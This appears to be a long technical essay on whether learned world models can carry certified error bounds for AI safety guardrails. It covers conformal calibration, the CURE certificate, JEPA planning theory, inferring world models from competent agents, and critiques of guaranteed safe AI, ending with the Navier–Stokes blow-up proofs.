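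It is therefore hard to certify a forecast using separate allowances for errors in the starting state and the model, because a good fit to past weather does not show that either allowance is large enough. Vonich and Hakim made some progress by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. Critics of guaranteed safe AI also cite chaos as a reason open-world models cannot have useful error bounds, but the strength of that argument depends on what a safety rule requires the model to predict.

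### Small errors that matter and large errors that don't

A large prediction error may not change which action is chosen. Lee and colleagues prove that if each action's predicted value is off by at most e, the action with the highest prediction is worse than the best one by at most 2e. They also prove that this choice is certain to be right if the true values of the two best actions differ by more than 2e.

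Zhu and colleagues give a more detailed bound. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and compare a proposed policy π₁ with a reference policy π₀, such as waiting for the worker to leave. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₀) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) − B(π₁) − B(π₀),

where B(π) limits the model's error in valuing policy π. The proof adds and subtracts the predicted values and then assumes that both errors work against the proposal. To get B, one adds up, over all steps, the expected value of

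(reward error) + (spread of predicted future values) × (total variation distance).

The spread is the difference between the best and worst totals that the model predicts from the next step onwards. If the spread is small, even a bad prediction at the current step adds little to B.

For a 12-step plan with rewards between 0 and 1 and perfect reward predictions, B is at most 66ε for each policy. At ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proposal's predicted advantage is more than 1.32 points out of a possible 12.

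B can be smaller than this because it averages only over the states that the policy would reach. However, testing one policy, such as a cautious robot's, gives limited information about another, such as a bolder robot's. If a new policy differs from a tested one with probability at most δ in each state, the bound needs an extra allowance of up to δH(H + 1)(H + 2)/6. For 12 steps and δ = 0.01, this is 3.64 points.

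Zhu and colleagues use two constructed examples to show that accuracy alone does not determine whether a decision is sound. The numbers and the warehouse setting here are illustrative.

In the first example, the robot can deliver a parcel by the left aisle, which works 50% of the time, or by the right aisle, which works 49.9% of the time. The model predicts 50.1% for the right aisle, so it ranks the aisles in the wrong order even though the total variation distance between the real and predicted outcomes is only 0.002. The same can happen at any distance ε > 0, however small, if the right aisle's real success rate is ½ − ε/2 and its predicted rate is ½ + ε/2.

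Choosing the wrong aisle makes a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point here. Tiny errors do more harm when a decision rule has a sharp threshold. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that switches to a worthless action whenever the predicted reward of some other action is above zero, so an arbitrarily small error makes it lose the entire reward. Guardrails have thresholds too. If a rule requires a gap of at least one metre, a predicted gap of 1.01 metres permits a route whose real gap is 0.99 metres.

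In the second example, the model correctly predicts that one action delivers the parcel with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾. The state also records whether a ceiling lamp is on. The model predicts that the lamp is always on after the action, but it is actually always off. No predicted state matches a real one, so the total variation distance is 1. But only the parcel affects the reward, so the model gives every policy exactly its real value.

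This is reassuring only if the lamp is irrelevant. If the lamp warned that someone was in the aisle, the same model would be dangerous. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of variables that matter, so it is harder for its developers to justify treating an error as harmless.

Ordinary training can also make a model fit irrelevant details at the expense of the outcomes that matter to a decision. Lee and colleagues imagine two programs that succeed 80% and 30% of the time. Each also writes ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries to its log, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse one. If a model must use a single probability for a program's success and all ten entries, it fits the data best with about 16% for the better program and 85% for the worse one, so choosing by its predictions always selects the worse program.

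The restriction to a single rate is artificial, but Lee and colleagues think the general problem is real and recommend predicting the better option directly. Their model, ForeCritic, picked the better of two machine-learning programs 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% when it had seen neither program in training. This approach looks like a good way to save computation, but it is less useful for a guardrail, which needs a predicted outcome to check.

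### Acting only when the advantage exceeds the error

Zhu and colleagues use their bound to decide when an agent should follow the world model's suggestion. The agent does so only if the predicted advantage exceeds the combined allowances for model error and sampling error. Otherwise it keeps its reference behaviour, and it can gather more evidence about promising suggestions.

They first tested the gate in small simulated worlds with 16 states, four actions and horizons of up to 12 steps. Over 11,520 requests, it cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. The data needed to confirm an advantage grew with the inverse square of its size, so an advantage half as large took about four times as much data.

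Qwen-AgentWorld, the language model that simulates software environments, then suggested changes to the tool calls of two other language models. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63.5% of tasks alone, 50.8% when it accepted every suggestion, and 91.6% when the gate decided which suggestions to accept. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-8B were 74.0%, 50.7% and 92.0%. The suggestions were the same with and without the gate, so the improvement came from deciding when to trust them. The error allowance in these tests came from calibration data, so the guarantee is statistical and applies to requests similar to those in that data. It also concerns expected reward relative to a reference, so a gated plan can still end badly on a particular run, or be unsafe because the reference was unsafe.

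When a deployed agent performs poorly, its records may not show whether the cause is its world model or how it chooses actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the records can be identical in both cases. In their construction, the model is exactly right about everything the agent does and wrong only about an action it never tries. No number of such records can distinguish the two cases, but deliberately trying that action can.

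### The CURE certificate

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the JEPA-Shield parking tests) also focuses on untried actions. Its method, CURE, applies to world models that generate a video of what each candidate action would do. A planner scores the videos, for instance by how close a robot arm ends up to its target, and favours the actions with the best scores. The planner's regret is how much worse its result is than that of the best available action, scaled so that the best action has a regret of 0 and a random one averages 1.

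CURE combines model error and support. Model error, ε̂, is the typical error in the predicted scores. Support is how well the training data cover the actions the planner would take. CURE measures it by dividing the planner's probability of taking an action by the action's frequency in the data. For example, an action that the planner always takes but that appears in 5% of the clips gets a weight of 20.

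For every fixed action b, the certificate compares the planner with a policy that always takes b:

Cert_b = (predicted advantage over b) − ε̂ × ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖,

where α̂_b and α̂_π are the weights for the two policies and ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the training data. The planner passes if Cert_b is above zero, or no more than a small tolerance below it, for every b.

Suppose there are only two actions, the planner prefers the rarer one, and the estimated model error ε̂ is 0.05. The penalty is 0.12 if the rare action makes up 25% of the data, 0.23 if it makes up 5%, and 0.71 if it makes up 0.5%. A predicted advantage of 0.3 would therefore exceed the penalty in the first two cases but not in the last, although ε̂ is the same in all three.

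Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a simulated ball-kicking task, a simulated robot arm, and block-pushing both in simulation and on real robot video. In simulated block-pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed CURE's check had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected the 22% of decisions with the best image-quality scores, those decisions had higher regret than the rest, 0.49 compared with 0.26.

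The certificate passed 37% of decisions where a quarter of the training clips departed from the usual action, but only 4% where one clip in 200 did. In the latter case, trying more candidate actions did not help, but adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Averaged over four tasks, the full method had a regret of 0.39 with low support, 0.18 with partial support and 0.11 with high support, compared with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.13 for the strongest competing method, which needed ten world models. These gains are worthwhile, but the real-video results are less direct evidence because a separate model had to estimate the outcomes of actions the robot never took.

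CURE's score is, in Ghosh's terms, closer to a diagnostic than a certificate, though the experiments suggest it is a good diagnostic. The regret inequality behind it is proven for the true model error and the true weights, but CURE estimates both. It estimates the error with a regression on validation clips and the weights with a fitted model of how people collected the data. If the error estimate is too low, a planner can pass when it should fail. Kim and colleagues state that their certification holds with high probability, but this still depends on the new scenes resembling the old ones. The error estimate is also likely to be least reliable for rare actions, since validation clips that resemble the training clips will contain few of them.

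This comparison would not establish safety even with perfect estimates, because it compares the planner with other available actions, and all of them might break the safety rule. It also uses an average error rather than an upper bound.

Zhu and colleagues provide a certificate in the strict sense for small, finite worlds. An auditor tries every action in every state many times, and a theorem turns the results into a limit on total variation distance that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. By their formula, a limit of 0.01 in a world with 16 states and four actions takes about 98,000 trials of each of the 64 state-action pairs, or 6.3 million in all. The auditor must also be able to return the world to any state and try again, which is possible in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people.

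## What test data can certify about a large learned model

Developers of large neural networks that predict video or robot motion rely on test cases and a few theorems about what such networks learn. Nobody can try every action in every state for these models, as an auditor can in a simulated world with 16 states, and nobody has equations that would give an a priori error bound for them.

### Rare failures

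Suppose a model makes no serious error in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without an error support a limit of 1%, and a limit of one error in a million requires about three million. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

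For 99% assurance over an eight-hour shift, the warehouse robot needed an error rate of about 0.00000017 per half-second step. Showing this takes about 17 million error-free steps, or 300 shifts. Successive steps resemble each other, so it is safer to count whole shifts as trials, but this also requires 300 error-free shifts. One robot could complete them in a year. However, a fleet of 100 robots, each failing in 1% of its shifts, could have an accident every day. Showing a failure rate of one in a million shifts would take 1,000 robots about eight years at one shift a day.

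This limit holds only for the conditions that supplied the trials. A simulator can run three million trials quickly, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator. A new version of the network also needs its own trials. For physical plants, Ghosh points out that the most informative cases are faults and near-accidents, which a careful operator avoids producing.

Error-free test results limit only the average error rate over the situations tested, while bounds on rollouts need a limit that holds in every state. A model that is always wrong in one situation out of 1,000 and right in all the others still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

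### Conformal prediction

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version of conformal prediction that works as follows:

1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. Run it on n other cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Choose a coverage level, such as 90%. Multiply it by n + 1 and round up to get a whole number k.
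4. Sort the errors and use the kth smallest as the margin around every new prediction.

Suppose a model predicts how far a worker will be from the robot in two seconds, and its errors on 19 calibration cases, in centimetres, are

4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34, 41, 55 and 90.

For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the margin is 55 cm. If the model predicts a gap of 1.8 metres, the range is 1.25 to 2.35 metres and the robot may proceed under its one-metre rule. If it predicts 1.4 metres, the range starts at 0.85 metres and the guardrail blocks the action.

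If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted order, and in 18 of those places it is no larger than 55 cm. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a network of any size, though a bad model gets a wide margin. The method also needs no prior beliefs about the model, unlike a Bayesian posterior.

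For 95% coverage, k is 19 and the margin grows to 90 cm. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the margin is infinite. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Conformal prediction therefore still needs many cases to show that failures are rare. Its coverage is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With only 19 cases, the true coverage of a single margin commonly differs from 90% by several percentage points.

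The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Distribution shift breaks it, for instance when a wet floor or a heavier load changes the physics, or when a warehouse hires temporary staff who don't know the robots.

### Coverage for each individual case

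Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% coverage overall could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

Coverage of 95% for each individual input would be better. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman on methods that guarantee this without assumptions about the data distribution. Any such method must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a particular combination of speeds and positions. This is because a finite data set cannot rule out a jump in behaviour at precisely that input. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar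 impossibility results for estimates of the conditional mean and median.

A weaker aim is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A developer can get this by requiring 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For groups as small as one case in 1,000, the overall level has to be 99.995%, which requires about 20,000 calibration cases and usually a very wide margin.

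There are two ways around this problem. One is to assume that nearby inputs behave similarly, which may be more reasonable for air temperatures than for people. The other is to restrict the guarantee to a limited family of groups, such as cases that resemble the present one. A warehouse could calibrate separately for workers who are walking, lifting or driving a forklift. Each group needs its own calibration data, and someone has to identify the dangerous group beforehand.

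### Calibrated planning in a learned latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a joint-embedding world model, the type LeCun advocates. In the safety tests, the model's latent state was 5 or 12 numbers for the current image, plus the change in each number since the previous image.

One method measures prediction errors on held-out transitions and calibrates a region that should contain the next error. If a plan of T steps is allowed to fail with probability δ, each step is allowed to fail with probability δ/T. The planner then computes a tube of latent states around its intended path. If every error stays inside its calibrated region, the real latent state stays inside the tube. The whole tube must also avoid states that a second network, with its own calibrated margin, classifies as unsafe.

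They ran safety tests on three simulated tasks, with 35 random starts and goals in each:

| Task and safety rule | Calibration transitions | Miss rate α | Safe runs: full method | Safe runs: rule enforced without the tube | Safe runs: no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm: avoid a range of joint angles | 200,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm moving a cube: stay below 9 cm | 98,800 | 0.1 | 94% | 31% | 0% |
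| Two arms moving a rope: clear an obstacle | 80,000 | 0.4 | 100% | 69% | 54% |

On the cube and rope tasks, the same planner with the same rule was much less safe without the tube. The full method also reached the goal safely more often than any other method compared, with a success rate of 89% on the rope task.

The certificate is weaker than these results suggest because the allowed miss rates are high. Half of each calibration set was used to estimate the shape of the errors, but the remaining 40,000 to 100,000 transitions are plenty for setting the margin. The appendix doesn't make clear whether the allowed miss rate α applies to a whole plan or to one step. If it applies to a plan, the rope guarantee is only 60%. If it applies to a step, the guarantees for the cube and rope are vacuous, because both tasks use ten-step plans and a miss rate of 0.1 per step already adds up to 1.

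The theorem also covers only the tube. The safety classifier has its own miss rate, and the proof assumes that a linear approximation of the network's dynamics is good enough for the controller's calculations. The test runs are independent evidence, but 35 clean runs give an upper limit of about 8% on the violation rate. For the cube, with two violations in 35 runs, the limit is about 17%.

The guarantee depends most heavily on exchangeability, because the model's errors while the planner is in control must resemble its errors on the calibration set. Nath and colleagues take calibration transitions from the same kind of expert demonstrations used to train the model, reasoning that a planner pursuing the same tasks will encounter similar transitions. They also fit an ellipsoid around 90% of the calibration states and require the tube to stay inside it.

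This is a sensible precaution, but it does not establish exchangeability. The ellipsoid restricts states but not actions, and a planner could stay in a part of it that the experts rarely visited. Safety rules can also cause a shift. In the cube task, the arm tended to lift the cube high because of the demonstrations, so the 9 cm rule forced it into behaviour that was probably less common in the data. This was the only task where the full method broke its rule, but two violations are too few to show that the shift caused them.

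### Planners and favourable errors

A planner's search makes exchangeability hard to maintain. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 routes past a worker, and the real gap on every route is 0.9 metres, which breaks the one-metre rule. The model's errors are independent from route to route and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A margin of 16 cm covers the model's overestimate of the gap on about 95% of routes.

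The planner picks the route with the largest predicted gap, which averages about 1.22 metres among 1,000 routes. Subtracting the 0.16-metre margin leaves 1.06 metres, so the guardrail approves the route. At least one bad route would pass in about 99% of such scenes. The margin would fail for only 5% of routes chosen at random, as promised, but the planner chooses from that 5%.

Real searches can be larger than this. For the rope task, Nath and colleagues' planner samples 2,048 action sequences and refines them six times. The example also omits that a network's errors tend to be larger and less predictable away from its training data. A search for high scores will tend to move towards such regions if the errors there happen to raise the scores. To counter this, the CURE method penalises actions that are scarce in the data.

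A developer could instead calibrate on the plans that the planner chooses. The test data would then match use, but a wider margin changes which plans the planner chooses, so the developer has to collect new data and check again. The developer could also calibrate on the largest error over all the candidate plans in a scene. In the example, that would give a margin of nearly 40 cm, and the guardrail would reject the bad routes in most scenes. However, this requires knowing what would have happened under plans the robot never carried out, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

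### Planning bounds for joint-embedding models

Two theoretical results from 2026 concern joint-embedding models directly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, connect the error in training to the quality of the resulting plans. They define a plan's regret as the best achievable probability of reaching the goal minus the plan's own probability. For a plan of T steps, their result has the form

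regret ≤ 2Tc √(A + S).

A is the approximation error from compressing the world into a latent state of k numbers, and S is the sample error from training on a finite data set. Increasing k reduces A but increases S. The factor c is the square root of the largest ratio of a goal state's frequency to a starting state's frequency.

The multi-step version assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, so it does not cover the warehouse worker. It also assumes that goal states are, on average, equally common after every action, and it analyses a modified training loss.

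Most of the constants cannot practically be determined for a deployed model. Calculating A requires a table of how often every possible observation follows every other, and calculating c requires the frequency of the rarest starting state. S includes a measure of how well the whole family of networks could fit random noise, and the known bounds on that measure tend to be very loose for large networks.

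One part of S can be worked out. It is

(8kκ² + 2k²κ⁴) × (√(ln(2/δ)/n) + δ),

where n is the number of training samples, δ is the chance that the bound fails and κ is the largest possible size of any entry in the latent state. The theory uses latent vectors of length 1, so κ is at least 1/√k and the first bracket is at least 10. With a million samples and δ = 0.0001, this part alone puts the bound at 0.36 or more for one step. After three steps the bound exceeds 1, which is vacuous because a regret cannot be larger than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 over 12 steps would take several trillion samples, since the error shrinks only with the fourth root of n.

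As printed, the finite-sample theorems also add a constant of at least 1 to the bound, which would make the bound vacuous for any amount of data. This appears to be a mistake, because Cui and colleagues' earlier theorems combine to give the same bound without the constant.

The theory is more useful as a guide to design. It predicts that a latent state of moderate size will help when much of the observation is unpredictable noise, and that errors will grow with the length of the plan. In Cui and colleagues' block-pushing tests, a standard model succeeded in 64% of trials at a horizon of 25, 25% at 50 and 7% at 75. Combining latent states from two depths of the network raised the best rates to 77%, 33% and 14%.

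### Recovering the world's true variables

The LeJEPA theorem that Ghosh discusses comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. They suppose that some unknown process turns N hidden variables z, such as positions and speeds, into images. Each variable follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), independently of the others, and changes by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

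where z′ is the next value, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely successive values agree.

LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive images similar latent states while keeping the overall distribution of latent states Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the best possible encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation, because any nonlinear distortion makes successive states harder to predict and so increases the training loss. For example, if the true variables have a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, a linear function of them does too, but a purely quadratic function has a correlation of 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73.

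Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and added noise, this guarantee is possible only if the variables are Gaussian. They checked the proofs by computer, taking some standard background results as given.

For an imperfect encoder, the expected squared error in the recovered variables is at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

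Here δ is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, and ε is how far the latent states are from being uncorrelated with unit variance. Engineers can measure ε, but finding δ requires knowing ρ, a property of the hidden world. Suppose there is one variable, ε is zero, and the latent state has a correlation of 0.85 between steps. The training loss is then the same whether ρ is 0.85 or 0.9. If ρ is 0.85, the encoder is perfect. If ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and the bound allows a squared error of 0.86, nearly as large as the variable's variance of 1.

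The result also assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. A further theorem shows that planning in the recovered variables is as good as planning in the true ones, but only if the cost function does not change when the variables are rotated. A rule about one particular variable, such as distance to a person, does not meet this condition. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign, which would be a better basis for such rules.

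In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 variables. Klindt and colleagues then trained an encoder on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the joint angles were drawn from the Gaussian process, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variance in the encoder's output. When the movements came from an arm trained to reach targets, the figure never exceeded 50%. They recommend collecting data from something close to random exploration. Conformal calibration of a planner instead needs data that resemble purposeful behaviour, so a developer who wants both guarantees would probably need two data sets.

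### Inferring accuracy from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals the agent must reach in order. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one: for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often. Then an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

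|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the robot will sound its horn at a worker 100 times. It wins if it turns left first and the worker stands still at most 85 times, or if it turns right first and the worker stands still more than 85 times. A competent agent picks the option more likely to win. By raising the threshold and noting where the agent switches from right to left, the observer learns roughly how often the worker stands still.

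If the true probability is 0.9, the agent handles goals of depth 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 4.5 percentage points. Quadrupling the depth roughly halves the error. The bound is less useful for rare events. With the same agent and a probability of 0.001, it allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons need not learn rare transitions, such as most accidents.

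The errors also add up across outcomes. If an action has 20 equally likely outcomes, the bound allows an error of 3.2 points on each, so the total variation distance could be as large as 0.32. Over a 12-step rollout, the simple bound Hε from the previous section would then be vacuous.

A second theorem shows that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the long-horizon theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

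The original proof covers agents that see the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, but its error bounds are looser. For an agent that acts at random, with the same depth and failure rate as in the horn example, the allowed error rises from 4.5 to about 8.5 percentage points.

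Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent meets the competence condition. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses actions from the current state alone, then for any failure rate below 1 some sufficiently deep goal will exceed it. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For δ below 0.5, their bound is

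|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the horn example, this gives 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.5. The second part does not shrink as n grows, so at this failure rate the older bound is tighter beyond a depth of roughly 1,500. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they lay on uncertified ones.

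To certify a transition, Lu and colleagues' procedure needs the true value of P, or a good estimate from a simulator, logs or experiments. They argue that some outside check of this kind is unavoidable, and prove that if an agent is incompetent at a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent. The method is therefore suitable for auditing an agent in a well-understood test environment, but it cannot supply error bounds for an environment that nobody has measured.

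Richens and colleagues' method does not need P, but an auditor still has to know the failure rate. Measuring it with 100 runs of a single horn goal would involve 10,000 horn soundings. Counting how often the worker stands still across those soundings would estimate the probability to within about 0.6 percentage points, compared with the theorem's 4.5. The theorem therefore helps mainly when there is other evidence of competence, such as long success at related tasks, but it is unclear how anyone would turn such evidence into a failure rate for every goal the proof uses.

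The theorems also require the environment to have a finite list of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A warehouse has no agreed list of states, and its probabilities may change, for example if workers stop reacting to a horn after hearing it 50 times. Finally, all three papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proofs rely on it returning to try the same action again. A permanent injury breaks this assumption, so the theorems do not cover environments where such injuries can happen, and these are the outcomes a guardrail most needs to predict.

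## Whether open-world physics rules out error bounds

The theorems about competent agents do not cover a warehouse. Physics looks like a better starting point, because its laws apply even in buildings nobody has measured. However, Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification, argued in 2024 that physics cannot supply the guarantees AI safety needs.

### Dickson's argument

Dickson starts from the premise that proofs work on symbols, not on the world. The main example is the Mars lander, whose engineers verified the software but not the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. If software failures don't overlap with other causes, perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson makes the same point about self-driving cars. Manufacturers have strong commercial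 reasons to want a proof that a car will not crash, but no car comes with one.

Dickson then argues that the systems of greatest concern are too complex to model. For example, a safety rule might forbid making DNA that could harm people. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would involve roughly 10^18 times as many cell-minutes, and human cells are much larger than the simulated one.

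Even with perfect physical laws and unlimited computing, a simulation needs a starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson concludes that developers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and doubts that AI will improve the models in time. This still leaves room for useful error bounds. Ghosh's cooling model was a rough approximation that predicted only tens of seconds ahead, yet it was useful for choosing air-conditioner settings. An approximation is a problem for a guardrail only if nobody can prove how rough it is. The fact that proofs concern symbols does not rule out error bounds, because the same is true of every bound in engineering. The complexity of living systems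 and the lack of measurements are more serious obstacles, because they may prevent anyone from proving a bound tight enough to use.

### Bounds without an exact starting state

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that complete data on the starting state is essential only for a model that predicts one exact future. A model that predicts a set of outcomes can also start from a set of states, and the verifier then checks the plan from every starting state consistent with the measurements.

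A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, shows that a system's position can be bounded even when it can't be predicted. Its motion is chaotic, so nobody can predict where its tip will be for long. But if each rod is one metre long, the tip can never be more than two metres from the pivot. Someone who wants to avoid being hit only needs to know the lengths of the rods.

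The method works less well when the outcome depends on details that nobody has measured. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing conservatively for uncertainty. But without good data, a conservative model has to include "toxic" among the possible outcomes for every new molecule, so the verifier rejects them all and the bound is sound but vacuous. For questions like this, Ammann's reply answers the claim that a bound is impossible but doesn't show that the bound would be useful.

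Advocates of formal verification also reply that they want to prove something narrower than Dickson supposes, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a given list. This requires a model of the machine and a way to compare each order with the list, but not a model of the human body. However, the guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

The same trade-off exists in software. Proving that a program never writes outside its own memory requires a model of the program and the computer it runs on. Proving that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server also requires a model of that server and every other machine the program can reach. Rules about what a system does are therefore much easier to verify than rules about all the possible consequences. This helps when verifying specific machines, but a general-purpose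 world model is supposed to predict the consequences.

### Known laws and usable predictions

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, rejects Dickson's claim that science has no complete set of rules for the physical world. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. These laws don't cover places such as black holes and the early universe, or energies above about 10^11 electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, ten billion times below that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite Carroll. Their most ambitious kind of world model would be a proven abstraction of these laws, and the safety specification would require the system to stay within the conditions where the laws are accurate.

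Carroll's claim is plausible, but knowing the laws does not mean anyone can calculate with them. The joint quantum state of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2^n numbers to write down. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Scientists therefore work up through levels, treating fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and so on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building world models in the same way and expect the computational cost to be a major challenge. A certified bound would also need a proven error for each change of level. If a prediction passes through three approximations with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, and each later one can magnify an earlier error by at most a factor L, then the total error is at most

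L²e₁ + Le₂ + e₃.

Engineers rarely have such numbers. They measure a fluid's viscosity in a laboratory instead of deriving it from the behaviour of molecules. Measuring it usually gives better predictions, but it leaves a gap in the proof.

Aircraft design shows that engineers can know the equations and still be far from usable predictions. They have had the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, for nearly 200 years. The engineer Justin Beroz, quoted by Kovac in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, says that a new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of that time and money is spent building and testing physical prototypes because the simulation software is so poor. Beroz runs a company that specialises in turbulence, so he has an interest in saying this, but the industry's continued use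 of wind tunnels supports his basic point.

### The Navier–Stokes blow-up

Known equations can also give predictions that no real fluid could follow. For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force, so this is Newton's second law for a fluid. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

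Mathematicians long wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found one in September 2026, with a proof that the Lean proof checker has confirmed. That blow-up relied on an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a November proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made with heavy use of AI, that a blow-up can happen without an outside force. This second proof also has a Lean version.

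A simplified example shows how infinite speed can arise in a finite time. If one flow without outside forces satisfies the equations, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast and goes through its changes in a quarter of the time. The November proof uses a flow that keeps reproducing its own pattern at smaller scales. Suppose the pattern halves in size each round and the first round takes 0.3 seconds. Infinitely many rounds then take

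0.3 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 0.4 seconds,

and the speed doubles in every one of them.

If the pattern begins as a swirl of air one centimetre across, moving at one metre per second, then after seven rounds it is less than a tenth of a millimetre across and moving at 128 metres per second. Air compresses noticeably above roughly 100 metres per second, so the assumption of constant density has already failed. After 17 rounds, the swirl would be about as small as the distance an air molecule travels between collisions, and air could no longer be treated as a smooth fluid. The equations therefore stop being valid for the swirl well before the blow-up.

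The proofs therefore don't imply that real air or water can reach infinite speed, and they give engineers little reason to distrust ordinary flow calculations. Kovac calls the scenario in OpenAI's proof so contrived that it is unlikely to matter for any real system. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations are an approximation with a "regime of validity", and that what matters is whether they are good enough within it.

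However, the proofs do matter for verification, because they show that some smooth starting flows do not stay at finite speed. A verifier therefore has to prove, for the starting states and horizon in question, that the flow stays slow enough and its features large enough for the equations to apply. Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a system stay within the domain of its theories would cover this if someone writes the limits down. Without those limits, a verifier could produce a valid proof about a flow that cannot exist.

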